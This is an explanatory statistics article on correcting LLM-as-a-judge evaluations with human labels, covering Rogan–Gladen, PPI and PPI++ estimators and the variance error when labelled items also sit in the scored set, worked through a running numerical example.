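# Using the same human labels to calibrate an automatic evaluator and to measure a system

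## Automatic judges, human labels and the jobs one label can do

Developers of systems that write text, such as translation engines, chatbots and coding tutors, want to know how often the output is good. People can grade the outputs, but that is slow and expensive. An automatic judge is a program that scores outputs in their place. Some judges are metrics that compare a translation with a reference text, some are small classifiers, and many are now large language models (LLMs) prompted to give a grade, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

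An automatic judge can score thousands of outputs for little money, but it makes mistakes, so evaluators often have people label a small share of the outputs too. These labels show how the judge errs, and evaluators tend to use them both to correct its scores and to measure the system directly. A chance feature of the labeled sample, such as an unusually easy batch, may then affect the result through both uses, while the formula for the uncertainty accounts for only one.

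Some vocabulary. System quality, written θ, is the mean human label the system would receive over the whole population of inputs. With yes-or-no labels it is the probability that an output is correct. The scored set is all N items that the judge has scored. The calibration set is the m items that have both a human label and a judge score, and the n unlabelled items have a judge score only. When the scored set includes the calibration set, N = n + m. (Published papers use these letters in conflicting ways, so it pays to check before copying a formula.)

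The human label is treated as the truth throughout. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state this explicitly, assuming that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, also treat the human label as the truth, but list this as a limitation of their theory because human raters err too.

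### Why the raw judge score is biased

The obvious summary of a judge's work is p̂, the share of outputs it accepts. Two probabilities determine how far p̂ strays from θ. Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that the judge accepts a correct output, and specificity, q0, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The accepted outputs are a mixture of correct ones that the judge rightly passed and incorrect ones that slipped through, so in the long run the judge accepts a share

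p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0).

The running example uses θ = 0.6, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. Out of 100 outputs, 60 are correct and the judge accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 40 incorrect ones, so the raw score is 66%, six points too high. The judge has scored N = 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled m = 200 of those, chosen at random, leaving n = 800 unlabelled. The error rates and sample sizes come from a simulation by Lee and colleagues, except that their 200 calibration items were separate from the 1,000 test items.

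Scoring more outputs does not reduce this bias. Even with a million outputs, p̂ would settle around 0.66. Subtracting six points from every score would not work either, because the size and direction of the error depend on the system. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when 0.3 × (1 − θ) equals 0.1 × θ, which happens at θ = 0.75. This judge's estimate is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it.

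Rearranging the formula gives p = J·θ + (1 − q0), where J = q1 + q0 − 1 is Youden's index. J is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge. In the example J is 0.6, so if the judge has the same q0 and q1 on two systems, a true difference of 10 points between them becomes 6 points in the raw scores.

Real judges vary widely on this measure. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs check feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge exactly at those limits has J = 0.21 and would give a score of about 88% to a system that is right 60% of the time. The judges' overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured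 J for two judges on answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that spans many academic subjects. The estimates ran from 0.09, for Mistral Large on one model's biology answers, to 0.67, for Gemma 4 31B on another model's mathematics answers. The running example is towards the upper end of that range.

A better judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In tests of eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the weakest model reversed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Polling the same judge repeatedly barely helped, because it mostly repeated its own errors. A jury of five copies of the weakest model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single copy. Detecting the errors therefore requires information from outside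 the judge, usually human labels. A modest number of labels is enough for a rough correction, because the evaluator needs only a few averages from them.

### From human labels to a corrected score

The simplest way to use the labels is to ignore the judge and average the human labels in the calibration set, which gives the human-only estimate. If 126 of the 200 labelled outputs are correct, this estimate is 126/200 = 0.63. It is unbiased because the outputs were selected at random, but another 200 outputs would have given a different estimate. The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would average out to over many repetitions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035, so the customary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or almost seven percentage points, on either side of the estimate.

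Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value when someone repeats the whole procedure with new inputs, new labels and new calculations. If the evaluator used the labels to choose a prompt or tune a formula, each repetition has to include that step. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but an estimate with a small standard error can still have poor coverage. On 1,000 items, the raw judge score has a standard error of only 0.015, less than half that of the human-only estimate. But its interval is centered around 0.66, and by the normal approximation it would contain the true value of 0.6 in about 2% of repetitions. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the raw score's interval also had coverage near zero at all but a few values of θ.

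Three corrections combine the labels with the judge's scores. To illustrate them on the same data, suppose the judge accepts 113 of the 126 outputs labelled correct, 22 of the 74 labelled incorrect, and 524 of the 800 unlabelled outputs.

The oldest of the three takes its name from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It runs the formula for p backwards:

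θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂0 − 1) / (q̂0 + q̂1 − 1).

Hats mark estimates. The labels give q̂1 = 113/126 = 0.897 and q̂0 = 52/74 = 0.703, and the unlabelled outputs give p̂ = 524/800 = 0.655. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore 0.358/0.600, or about 0.60. Its denominator is the estimated J, which is near zero when the judge is close to guessing, so a small error in q̂1 or q̂0 then causes a large error in the result.

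Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the judge's average error instead of its two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any machine-made prediction, including those about proteins and galaxies. The PPI estimate of a mean is the judge's average score on the unlabelled items plus the average of (human label − judge score) on the calibration set. The judge accepted 135 of the 200 labelled outputs, or 67.5%, and people accepted 63%, so the judge's rate was 4.5 points too high. Subtracting that from its 65.5% acceptance rate on the unlabelled outputs gives 61%. To get the standard error, Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the variance of the judge's error by m and the variance of its score by n, add the results and take the square root. Adding them is valid because the two averages come from different items, which is no longer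 true if the scored average also includes the labelled items.

PPI trusts the judge's scores fully, apart from their average error, and with a poor judge that can make the estimate noisier than the labels alone would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ:

θ̂ = (mean human label) + λ × (mean judge score, unlabelled − mean judge score, labelled).

At λ = 0 the formula returns the human-only estimate, and at λ = 1 it returns the PPI estimate. In the example, the judge accepted a slightly larger share of the labelled outputs (67.5%) than of the unlabelled ones (65.5%), a hint that the labelled batch was a little better than average. The estimate should therefore come down from 0.63, and λ sets how far.

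PPI++ chooses the weight from the data. The theoretical optimum is s/(1 + m/n), where the slope s is the covariance of human label and judge score divided by the variance of the judge score. With yes-or-no verdicts, s is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of rejected outputs that are correct. In the running example these shares are 82% and 18%, so s is 0.64, and dividing by 1 + m/n = 1.25 gives an ideal weight of 0.51. An evaluator does not know these quantities and must estimate them. The made-up draw gives an estimated weight λ̂ of 0.50 and a PPI++ estimate of 0.62.

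A single draw is no evidence about which formula is best, but the formulas rest on different assumptions. PPI and PPI++ need labelled items that resemble the unlabelled ones, which random selection ensures. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan–Gladen estimator can be used even when the calibration set has a different share of correct outputs from the unlabelled set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

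### Six jobs for one label

An evaluator can put a human label to any of the following uses.

1. Estimate the system's mean. Each label from a random draw is direct evidence about θ. The human-only estimate uses the labels for this and nothing else.
2. Estimate the judge's error rates. In the running example about 120 labels inform q̂1 and about 80 inform q̂0. The average error in PPI belongs here too.
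3. Set the weight. The covariance in λ̂ pairs each human label with the judge's score for the same item, so only labelled items can supply it.
4. Train, prompt or recalibrate the judge. This covers fine-tuning a model on the labels and pasting labelled examples into its prompt. It also covers rewording the prompt until agreement improves, or picking the cut-off that turns a numerical score into a verdict.
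5. Select a judge or report its accuracy. The product is a statement about the judge, such as "91% agreement with our annotators", or a ranking of several judges.
6. Correct the scores of several systems. Labels on one system's outputs, or on a pooled sample, supply the correction for all of them.

Some labels can calibrate a judge but can't measure a system on their own. In part of their simulation, Lee and colleagues drew 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs for calibration. The plain average of such labels is 0.5 whatever the system's quality.

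Plain PPI is a helpful baseline because, as written above, it uses each label exactly once, in the difference between label and score. The average of these differences does the first two jobs together. When the same labels also set a weight, each label is used more than once. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ uses the labels to estimate both the mean and the quality of the judge's scores. They ask when a sample too small to estimate the mean precisely can be trusted to assess the judge. The question is awkward because small samples are the reason for using a judge.

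Other pairings are just as common. For a showcase based on WMT21, the 2021 round of an annual machine translation competition, von Däniken and colleagues had 527 expert annotations for each translation system. They used these to form a first estimate of the system's quality, then used the same 527 to estimate the automatic metrics' error rates. Their notation separates human ratings, metric ratings, and ratings for estimating the metric's errors, which makes the reuse easier to spot than in most papers.

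The fourth job, tuning the judge, is harder to see from outside because it often happens before anyone thinks of the work as statistics. The theory in *Prediction-Powered Inference* assumes a predictor independent of the labelled data, such as one trained on other data. Tuning a judge's prompt on the calibration set breaks that assumption. One remedy is cross-fitting, which fits on all but one fold of the labels, applies the fit to the remaining fold, repeats this for each fold, and averages the results.

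The same labels can also easily end up both tuning an evaluator and measuring its error. Jain and colleagues pooled the votes of their 14 judges and rejected an output whenever at least four judges objected. They chose four because it gave the smallest maximum error on the six systems they had annotated, and the 2.8% error they report for the method is the error at that threshold. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold needs human labels. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tools built around LLM judges seldom keep one set of examples for tuning the judge and another for checking it, although machine learning has long kept validation and test sets apart.

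*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines the last two jobs. It uses human scores from machine translation campaigns to compare translation systems, using PPI. It also uses human scores to rank automatic metrics by how much annotation each would save, which can be calculated from the labelled examples alone. Someone could therefore use the same labels to pick the top-ranked metric and then to compare systems with it.

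Fiedler examines the sixth job. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system, labels for one system can be reused for the next, and comparing two systems takes half the annotation. The Rogan–Gladen estimator suits this reuse because q̂1 and q̂0 nominally describe only the judge. PPI++, by contrast, generally needs labels on each system's own outputs.

### Reusing a label and reusing a score

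Each item in the calibration set has a human label and a judge's score, and someone evaluating a system can reuse either one. The two kinds of reuse are easy to confuse, because "the calibration items are in the test set" could describe both.

The average judge score in PPI can be taken over the 800 unlabelled outputs, which gives 0.655 in the example, or over all 1,000, which gives 0.659. Averaging over all 1,000 uses the judge's 200 scores on the labelled items in two averages, but it doesn't put the human labels to any additional use. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in the PPI++ paper that averaging over everything is algebraically the same as averaging over the unlabelled items with the weight 1/(1 + m/n). That weight is 0.8 in the example, and both calculations give 0.614. Reusing the scores in PPI therefore only changes the weight, to a value that m and n determine before anyone reads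 a label.

When the mean human label and the covariance used to compute the weight λ̂ come from the same 200 people's decisions, the weight varies from sample to sample together with the mean it is meant to improve. The same is true of a prompt or cut-off tuned on those labels.

Both kinds can occur in one paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the calibration and test sets as disjoint, and computes the Rogan–Gladen estimator and PPI with the sets kept separate. The most efficient estimator it proposes first uses the calibration labels to learn how often accepted and rejected outputs are correct. It then averages the resulting predictions over all N items, including the labelled ones, and adds a correction computed from the same labels. This estimator therefore uses the labels twice, which the definition of the sets as disjoint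 does not reveal.

### Questions to put to an evaluation

Methods sections seldom list the uses of a label, but a few questions usually bring them out.

- How did the evaluators choose the items to label? A random draw from the scored set can support an estimate of θ. A balanced or hand-picked set can support only error rates.
- Does the average judge score include the labelled items? If so, the evaluation reuses scores.
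- Which numbers in the final formula came from the labels? Look for q̂1 and q̂0, an average error, and a weight.
- Had anyone looked at these labels before the judge took its final form? Discarded prompts count, and so do cut-offs.
- How many judges did the evaluators try, and does the accuracy they report for the winner come from the labels that picked it?
- Whose outputs did people label? If the answer is one system's, and the paper corrects the scores of three, the three corrected scores share their errors.
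- Which of these quantities did the interval calculation treat as known?

In a case that Arawjo describes as typical of recent published work, a researcher compares three writing interfaces with 1,000 participants, has an LLM judge grade the essays, and collects human ratings for some of them. The researcher reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance) and runs the significance tests on the raw judge scores. As the case is described, the labels have only the fifth job. They aren't used twice, but nothing corrects the judge's scores, so its bias carries over into the findings. If the researcher had also reworded the grading prompt until kappa reached 0.7, the labels would have had the fourth job too, and kappa would describe agreement on the same essays that shaped the prompt. Switching the tests to PPI++ with those same ratings would add the first three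 jobs.

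## When labelled items are also part of the scored set

An evaluator who has run a judge on all 1,000 outputs will naturally average the judge's scores over all of them, including the 200 that people labelled. If the evaluator fixed the judge's prompt and cut-off in advance, this adds no bias to PPI and negligible bias to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But the usual standard error no longer applies, because the judge's mean and the human correction share 200 items.

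Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, calls a labelled subsample of the scored pool "the standard case". In a small evaluation, the overlap can be large. Arawjo demonstrates evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations, on 80 items per model with 25 human labels. If those 25 are among the 80, 31% of the scored items are labelled.

### One formula with three weights

Let Y be the human label and F the judge's score. With the whole scored set in place of the unlabelled items, the PPI++ formula becomes

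θ̂ = (mean of Y, calibration set) + λ × (mean of F, scored set − mean of F, calibration set).

As before, λ = 0 gives the human-only estimate and λ = 1 gives PPI. Rogan–Gladen fits the same mould, though this takes a line of algebra. The relation p = J·θ + (1 − q0) describes the population, but it also holds exactly inside the calibration set, once the estimates replace the true values:

mean of F, calibration set = Ĵ × (mean of Y, calibration set) + (1 − q̂0).

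In the running example that is 0.600 × 0.63 + 0.297 = 0.675, the judge's acceptance rate on the 200 labelled outputs. Subtracting this rate from p̂ and dividing by Ĵ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate minus the mean human label. So Rogan–Gladen is the common formula with λ = 1/Ĵ.

This weight is at least 1 for any judge that beats guessing, and it is 1.67 for the running example's judge. Chen and colleagues estimated q0 + q1 for two LLM judges on human votes between pairs of chatbots and got values from 1.14 to 1.46, which give weights from 7.1 down to 2.2. With a weight of 7.1, a chance difference of one percentage point between the judge's acceptance rates on the labelled batch and the scored set moves the estimate by about seven points.

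On the made-up draw from the running example, the bracket is 0.659 − 0.675 = −0.016. Rogan–Gladen then gives 0.603, next to PPI's 0.614.

When people label every scored item, the bracketed term is zero and all the estimators return the human-only estimate, whatever the weight. Similarly, if someone measures the judge's error rates on some items and then uses them to correct the judge's score on those same items, the result will equal the human mean exactly. The algebra guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the correction works.

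### The missing covariance

To get the usual variance, regroup the estimate as λ × (mean of F, scored set) plus the calibration-set mean of (Y − λF). The usual formula adds the variances of the two parts:

λ²Var(F)/N + Var(Y − λF)/m.

Adding the variances of the two parts is right when the calibration set and the scored set are independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues assume. If the calibration set lies inside the scored set, the variance of the sum also includes twice the covariance of the parts.

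Working it out takes three steps, for a fixed λ and a calibration set drawn at random from the scored set.

1. Each labelled item enters the judge's mean with weight 1/N and the correction with weight 1/m. It therefore adds λ·Cov(F, Y − λF)/(N·m) to the covariance. Unlabelled items add nothing, because they are absent from the correction.
2. There are m labelled items, so the total is λ·Cov(F, Y − λF)/N.
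3. The slope s is Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), so Cov(F, Y − λF) equals (s − λ)Var(F).

Doubling the total and moving it to the other side gives the error in the usual formula:

usual variance − true variance = 2λ(λ − s)Var(F)/N.

The interval is too wide if λ exceeds s, too narrow if λ lies between 0 and s, and right if λ equals s. Suppose the labelled batch contains, by chance, more than its share of outputs that the judge scores highly. The judge's overall mean rises a little, since the batch is part of it. For each unit of judge score, the human labels in the correction tend to rise by s, while λF rises by λ. If λ is larger than s, the correction falls and offsets part of the rise in the judge's mean. If λ is smaller, the correction also rises and adds to the error.

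Putting the covariance back in and collecting terms gives a tidier expression for the true variance:

Var(Y)/N + (1/m − 1/N) × Var(Y − λF).

As a check, setting m = N leaves Var(Y)/m, the variance of the human-only estimate, which is what complete overlap should produce.

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people labelled all N outputs, since another N inputs would give a slightly different mean. The second comes from labelling only m of them. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) splits the variance in the same way for an estimator that averages predictions over every item, labelled or not. The paper compares ways of choosing which items to label, and only the second part of the variance depends on that choice. The factor (1/m − 1/N) applies when the number of labels is fixed and every output is equally likely to be labelled. If the evaluator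 instead decides at random, separately for each output, whether to label it, and divides by the expected number of labels, the random count adds variance unless the judge's average error is zero.

When the N outputs are the whole target, as with a fixed list of benchmark questions that nobody intends to generalise from, the first term drops out. Mozer explains that survey statisticians treat the target as a fixed set by default, and that their "difference estimator" from the 1970s is algebraically the same as PPI.

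Other published results agree with the formula. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the λ = 1 case for a random labelled subset. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, state a theorem for any weight, which gives the same variance when applied to a mean.

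Two published variants need care. Lee and Kim rewrite their result as the usual formula, Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/m. That step is valid only if the judge's error is uncorrelated with its score (s = 1). Mozer's formula for a nested calibration set has Var(F)/N where the first term should be Var(Y)/N. The difference is trivial if human labels and judge scores vary about equally, but serious if the judge's scores vary much less.

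### Standard errors in the running example

For the running example's judge, Var(Y) is 0.24, Var(F) is 0.2244 and the slope s is about 0.64. PPI (λ = 1) and Rogan–Gladen (λ = 1.67) have weights above the slope, so the usual formula overstates the uncertainty of both.

| Estimator | Weight λ | Usual formula, labelled items kept | True, labelled items kept | True, labelled items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
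| Human-only | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.052 |

In the Rogan–Gladen row, Var(Y − λF) is 0.383, so the usual variance is 0.000623 + 0.001917 = 0.00254 and the standard error is 0.050. The omitted term is 2 × 1.67 × (1.67 − 0.64) × 0.2244/1,000, or about 0.00077. Subtracting it leaves 0.00177, for a standard error of 0.042. In the last column, the judge's mean covers only the 800 unlabelled outputs, so the two parts are independent.

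The usual formula gives a Rogan–Gladen interval of about ±10 points, when ±8 would be enough. By the normal approximation, this nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 98% of the time. The excess width of the PPI interval is much smaller, and its coverage is about 97%.

The standard error of 0.050 would be correct if the 200 labelled outputs were separate from the 1,000 scored ones. That design would use 1,200 outputs, yet its Rogan–Gladen estimate would be less precise than the estimate from the overlapping study, which uses only 1,000. Rogan–Gladen is too sensitive to chance differences between the labelled and scored batches, and overlap shrinks those differences because the calibration set is part of the scored set.

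Even the true 0.042 is worse than using the human labels alone. The true variance is lower than the human-only variance only when λ is between 0 and 2s, which is 1.28 in the example. PPI's λ is in this range, but Rogan–Gladen's is not. With yes-or-no labels and verdicts, Rogan–Gladen has lower variance than the human-only estimate exactly when the squared correlation between label and verdict is above one half, and for this judge it is 0.39.

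The usual formula's error depends mostly on the labelled share, m/N. With the same judge and 200 labels out of 10,000 scored outputs, the formula overstates the Rogan–Gladen standard error by only 2%. The overstatement is 20% with 200 labels out of 1,000, and 31% with Arawjo's 25 labels out of 80. If people had labelled all 200 of 200 scored outputs, the estimate would be the human average, which has a standard error of 0.035, but the usual formula would give 0.071.

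### When the interval is too narrow

When labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, this kind of overlap can make the PPI and Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide but never too narrow. The PPI interval would be too narrow only if the slope s exceeded 1, which it can't, because s is the difference between two proportions. The Rogan–Gladen interval would be too narrow only if s exceeded the weight 1/J. That can't happen with a judge that beats guessing, because s equals the squared correlation divided by J, and a squared correlation is at most 1.

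Graded scores are more of a problem. Chen and colleagues remark that LLMs tend to give similar judgements and avoid extreme categories. If human scores range widely while the judge's scores cluster in the middle, each extra point from the judge can correspond to more than one extra point from people. The slope is then greater than PPI's weight of 1.

Take human scores with a standard deviation of 1, judge scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The slope is 0.8 × 1/0.5 = 1.6. Suppose people label half of the scored items and the evaluator uses PPI. Then Var(Y − F) is 1 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.45, and with m = N/2 the usual variance is

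0.25/N + 0.45/(N/2) = 1.15/N.

The omitted term is 2 × (1 − 1.6) × 0.25/N = −0.30/N, which makes the true variance 1.45/N. The stated standard error is therefore about 89% of the true one (√(1.15/1.45)), so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 92% of the time. Mozer's version of the nested formula would do worse here, since it gives 0.70/N, less than half the true variance.

This judge ranks outputs well. Its only fault is a compressed scale, which an evaluator who checks just the correlation would not notice.

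The shortfall shrinks quickly as the labelled share falls. With the same scores and 5% of items labelled, the stated standard error is 98% of the true one. A steeper slope has little effect on the shortfall. In the most extreme setting Chen and colleagues simulated, the judge gives 1, 2 or 3 to outputs whose average human scores are 1, 2 and 9, so the slope is 4. They kept the labelled and scored sets separate, but if the judge's mean had included the labelled items, with a fifth of all items labelled, PPI's stated standard error would still be 96% of the true one.

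The usual formula can miss at most half of the true variance. The missing part is largest when λ is half the slope, where it equals half the squared correlation times Var(Y)/N, and the true variance is always at least Var(Y)/N. The stated standard error is therefore at least about 71% of the true one, and by the normal approximation a nominal 95% interval covers at least about 83% of the time. However, the usual variance for Rogan–Gladen can exceed the true one by any amount as J approaches zero. These results assume a fixed weight λ, and estimating it from the same labels adds further error.

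### The interval of Lee and colleagues and its Chatbot Arena test

Lee and colleagues provide a ready-made interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with a short Python function to compute it. It starts from the variance

[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² × q̂0(1 − q̂0)/m0 + θ̂² × q̂1(1 − q̂1)/m1 ] / Ĵ²,

where m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled outputs that people marked correct and incorrect, and n is the number of outputs in a separate test set. The three terms are the uncertainty in the acceptance rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. They add up without any covariance because, as the derivation in the paper's appendix states, the test set and the calibration set are independent. For a random calibration set, this is the usual formula with λ = 1/J.

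To adjust the interval for small samples, the evaluator first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind q̂1 and q̂0, and about two of each to the test set. The centre then moves slightly, and any limit below 0 or above 1 is set to 0 or 1. For the made-up draw, with only the 800 unlabelled outputs as the test set, the resulting interval runs from 49% to 70%, compared with 56% to 70% for the simple human-only interval.

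In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, the coverage of the adjusted interval stayed close to 95% at all 21 values of θ. They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. They estimated the win rate of each of six models, which is the probability that people prefer its answer to an opponent's. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers.

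Lee and colleagues randomly split the human-labelled pairs into a test set (90%) and a calibration set (10%). They hid the test set's votes from the estimator, computed the interval and checked whether it contained the true win rate. Over 100 splits, coverage was 95% for Claude-v1, 96% for Alpaca-13B, 97% for FastChat-T5-3B and GPT-4, and 99% for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. The average interval length was between 0.18 and 0.27, or roughly 9 to 13 points either side of the centre.

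This is good evidence for the interval under the conditions it assumes, with two qualifications. First, each coverage figure comes from 100 splits and has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between models may be noise. Second, the "true" win rate was the average human vote over the same pairs that went into the splits, so the test includes the variation from choosing calibration pairs but not the variation from collecting the pairs in the first place. The omitted variation is small when only 10% of the pairs are in the calibration set. For a judge like the one in the running example, it is about 5% of the variance, enough to raise coverage from 95% to almost 96%.

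The splits were disjoint, so the test does not directly show what happens when the sets overlap. If the calibration pairs had stayed in the test set, the stated standard error for the running example's judge would have been about 10% too large, and coverage of the population value would have been about 97%. 100 splits are too few to distinguish that reliably from 95%.

An evaluator who wants to use this interval with overlapping sets can put N in place of n and subtract

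2 × [ θ̂ × q̂1(1 − q̂1) + (1 − θ̂) × q̂0(1 − q̂0) ] / (N × Ĵ²)

from the variance. In the running example this is 0.00077, the same omitted term as before. This version also works if the evaluator picks the calibration items by their human label, for instance 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, as long as the judge's verdicts play no part in the choice. (How best to divide the labels between the two kinds is a separate matter of planning.)

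### Removing the labelled items or keeping them

To make the stated uncertainty match the estimate, the evaluator can leave the labelled items out of the judge's mean, which makes the usual formula correct with n in place of N. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep them and include the covariance.

Gao and colleagues take the first approach. Their automatic metrics score every translation, but the PPI estimate averages the metric only over the translations without human scores. This needs no new formula and suits existing software, such as the algorithms of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which take the labelled data and the unlabelled inputs as separate arguments. Someone who passes the full set of 1,000 as the "unlabelled" argument creates the overlap problem and gets no warning.

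However, removing the labelled items from the scored set can make the estimates less precise. In the running example, it raises the standard error from 0.031 to 0.034 for PPI and from 0.042 to 0.052 for Rogan–Gladen. Averaging over all the items is equivalent to averaging over the unlabelled ones with a smaller weight, so removing the labelled items without changing λ has the same effect as keeping them and multiplying λ by N/n. With 800 of 1,000 outputs unlabelled, the weight rises by a quarter, from 1 to 1.25 for PPI and from 1.67 to 2.08 for Rogan–Gladen. The best weight when the labelled items are kept is the slope s, which is 0.64 here, so removal moves both estimators further from it. Rogan–Gladen's weight is above the slope for every imperfect judge, so removal always makes its estimate noisier in those cases.

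For PPI, the effect of removing the labelled items from the scored set depends on the judge. In the example with compressed scores and half the items labelled, removing them doubles the effective weight from 1 to 2. That is closer to the best weight, 1.6, so the variance falls slightly, from 1.45/N to 1.40/N.

The two routes are equally precise if the evaluator can choose the weight. Zou and colleagues keep the labelled items, and note that their results also hold for the unlabelled mean if the weight changes to match. In the running example, each route has a standard error of 0.029 at its best weight.

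Removing the labelled items from the scored set can bias the estimate if the calibration set isn't a random draw. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, and the calibration set contains 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. Of the 800 that remain, 500 are correct, or 62.5%. A Rogan–Gladen estimate based on those 800 would target 62.5% instead of the true 60%, and adding more labels chosen in this way would widen the gap. Averaging the judge's scores over all 1,000 outputs avoids this.

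For a random calibration set, keeping the labelled items in the scored set takes little extra work. On the made-up draw, the labels give estimates of 0.233 for Var(Y) and 0.173 for Var(Y − F). The variance of the PPI estimate is 0.233/1,000 + (1/200 − 1/1,000) × 0.173 = 0.000925, so its standard error is 0.030. The estimate is 61.4%, with a 95% interval from 55.4% to 67.4%.

Keeping the labelled items and correcting the variance is the better default for Rogan–Gladen, and for PPI with yes-or-no labels and verdicts. Removing them is reasonable when the labelled items are a random draw and a small share of the scored set, because removal then has almost no downside and any standard package will compute the interval correctly.

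## Estimating system quality and judge accuracy together from all the data

In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was less precise than the 200 human labels on their own, even though it also used the judge's scores. One can instead estimate system quality (θ) and the judge's sensitivity and specificity together, using every label and every score. Each human label then helps to estimate both θ and the judge's error rates. This doesn't count the same evidence twice, as long as each judge score enters the calculation only once.

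### Why one label can inform θ and the error rates

Take a labelled output with human label Y and judge's verdict F. The probability of this pair is

P(Y, F) = P(Y) × P(F given Y).

P(Y) depends only on the system. It is θ for a correct output and 1 − θ for an incorrect one. P(F given Y) depends only on the judge's error rates. For example, the probability that an output is correct and the judge accepts it is θ × q1, and the probability that an output is incorrect and the judge rejects it is (1 − θ) × q0.

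In the made-up draw, people marked 126 of the 200 labelled outputs correct and 74 incorrect, which is evidence about θ. The judge accepted 113 of the 126 correct outputs and rejected 13, which is evidence about q1. It accepted 22 of the 74 incorrect outputs and rejected 52, which is evidence about q0. The number of correct outputs in the batch provides no information about the rate at which the judge accepts them.

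Chen and colleagues confirm this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each unknown and how much an error in one estimate affects another. For the labelled pairs, every entry that measures the effect of one error on another is zero, so even if the labelled batch happens to contain too many correct outputs, q̂1 and q̂0 are no more likely to be too high than too low.

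The human-only estimate uses the 200 labels only to estimate P(Y), while the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the 800 unlabelled outputs uses them only for q̂1 and q̂0, which depend on P(F given Y). The errors of the two estimates are therefore uncorrelated in large samples, even though they share labels, so an analyst can average them as if they came from separate studies. The best average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The standard errors are 0.035 for the human-only estimate and 0.052 for Rogan–Gladen, which gives weights of 69% and 31%. On the made-up draw, the combined estimate is 0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.597, or 0.62, and its standard error is 0.029, lower than that of either estimate alone.

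### The joint likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknowns. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of values that makes the data most probable. For this problem, Chen and colleagues write the logarithm of the likelihood as one part for the labelled pairs plus another for the unlabelled scores. As before, m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled outputs that people marked correct and incorrect. Let t1 be the number of those correct outputs that the judge accepted, t0 the number of those incorrect outputs that it rejected, and k the number of unlabelled outputs that it accepted. After grouping terms, the labelled part is

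m1 log θ + m0 log(1 − θ) + t1 log q1 + (m1 − t1) log(1 − q1) + t0 log q0 + (m0 − t0) log(1 − q0),

and the unlabelled part is

k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), where p = J·θ + (1 − q0).

In the made-up draw, m1 = 126, m0 = 74, t1 = 113, t0 = 52, k = 524 and n = 800.

The unlabelled part can't separate the three unknowns, because it depends on them only through the acceptance rate p. A 66% acceptance rate could come from a good system with a strict judge or from a poor system with a lenient one. We can use the labelled pairs to tell these cases apart.

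Without the terms m1 log θ + m0 log(1 − θ), the likelihood is maximized at the Rogan–Gladen estimate, unless that estimate falls outside 0 to 1. Leaving the terms out is right when the calibration set was deliberately balanced, because its split then contains no information about θ. With a random calibration set, leaving them out discards the most direct evidence about the system, which is why Rogan–Gladen can do worse than an estimate from the human labels alone.

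Chen and colleagues find the maximum numerically. With yes-or-no labels and verdicts there is a shortcut, because the probability of a pair also factors the other way, into P(F) × P(Y given F). All 1,000 scores inform P(F), and the judge accepted 659 of them. Only the labelled items inform P(Y given F). Among those, 113 of the 135 accepted outputs were correct (83.7%), as were 13 of the 65 rejected ones (20%). The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore

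θ̂ = 0.659 × 0.837 + 0.341 × 0.200 = 0.620.

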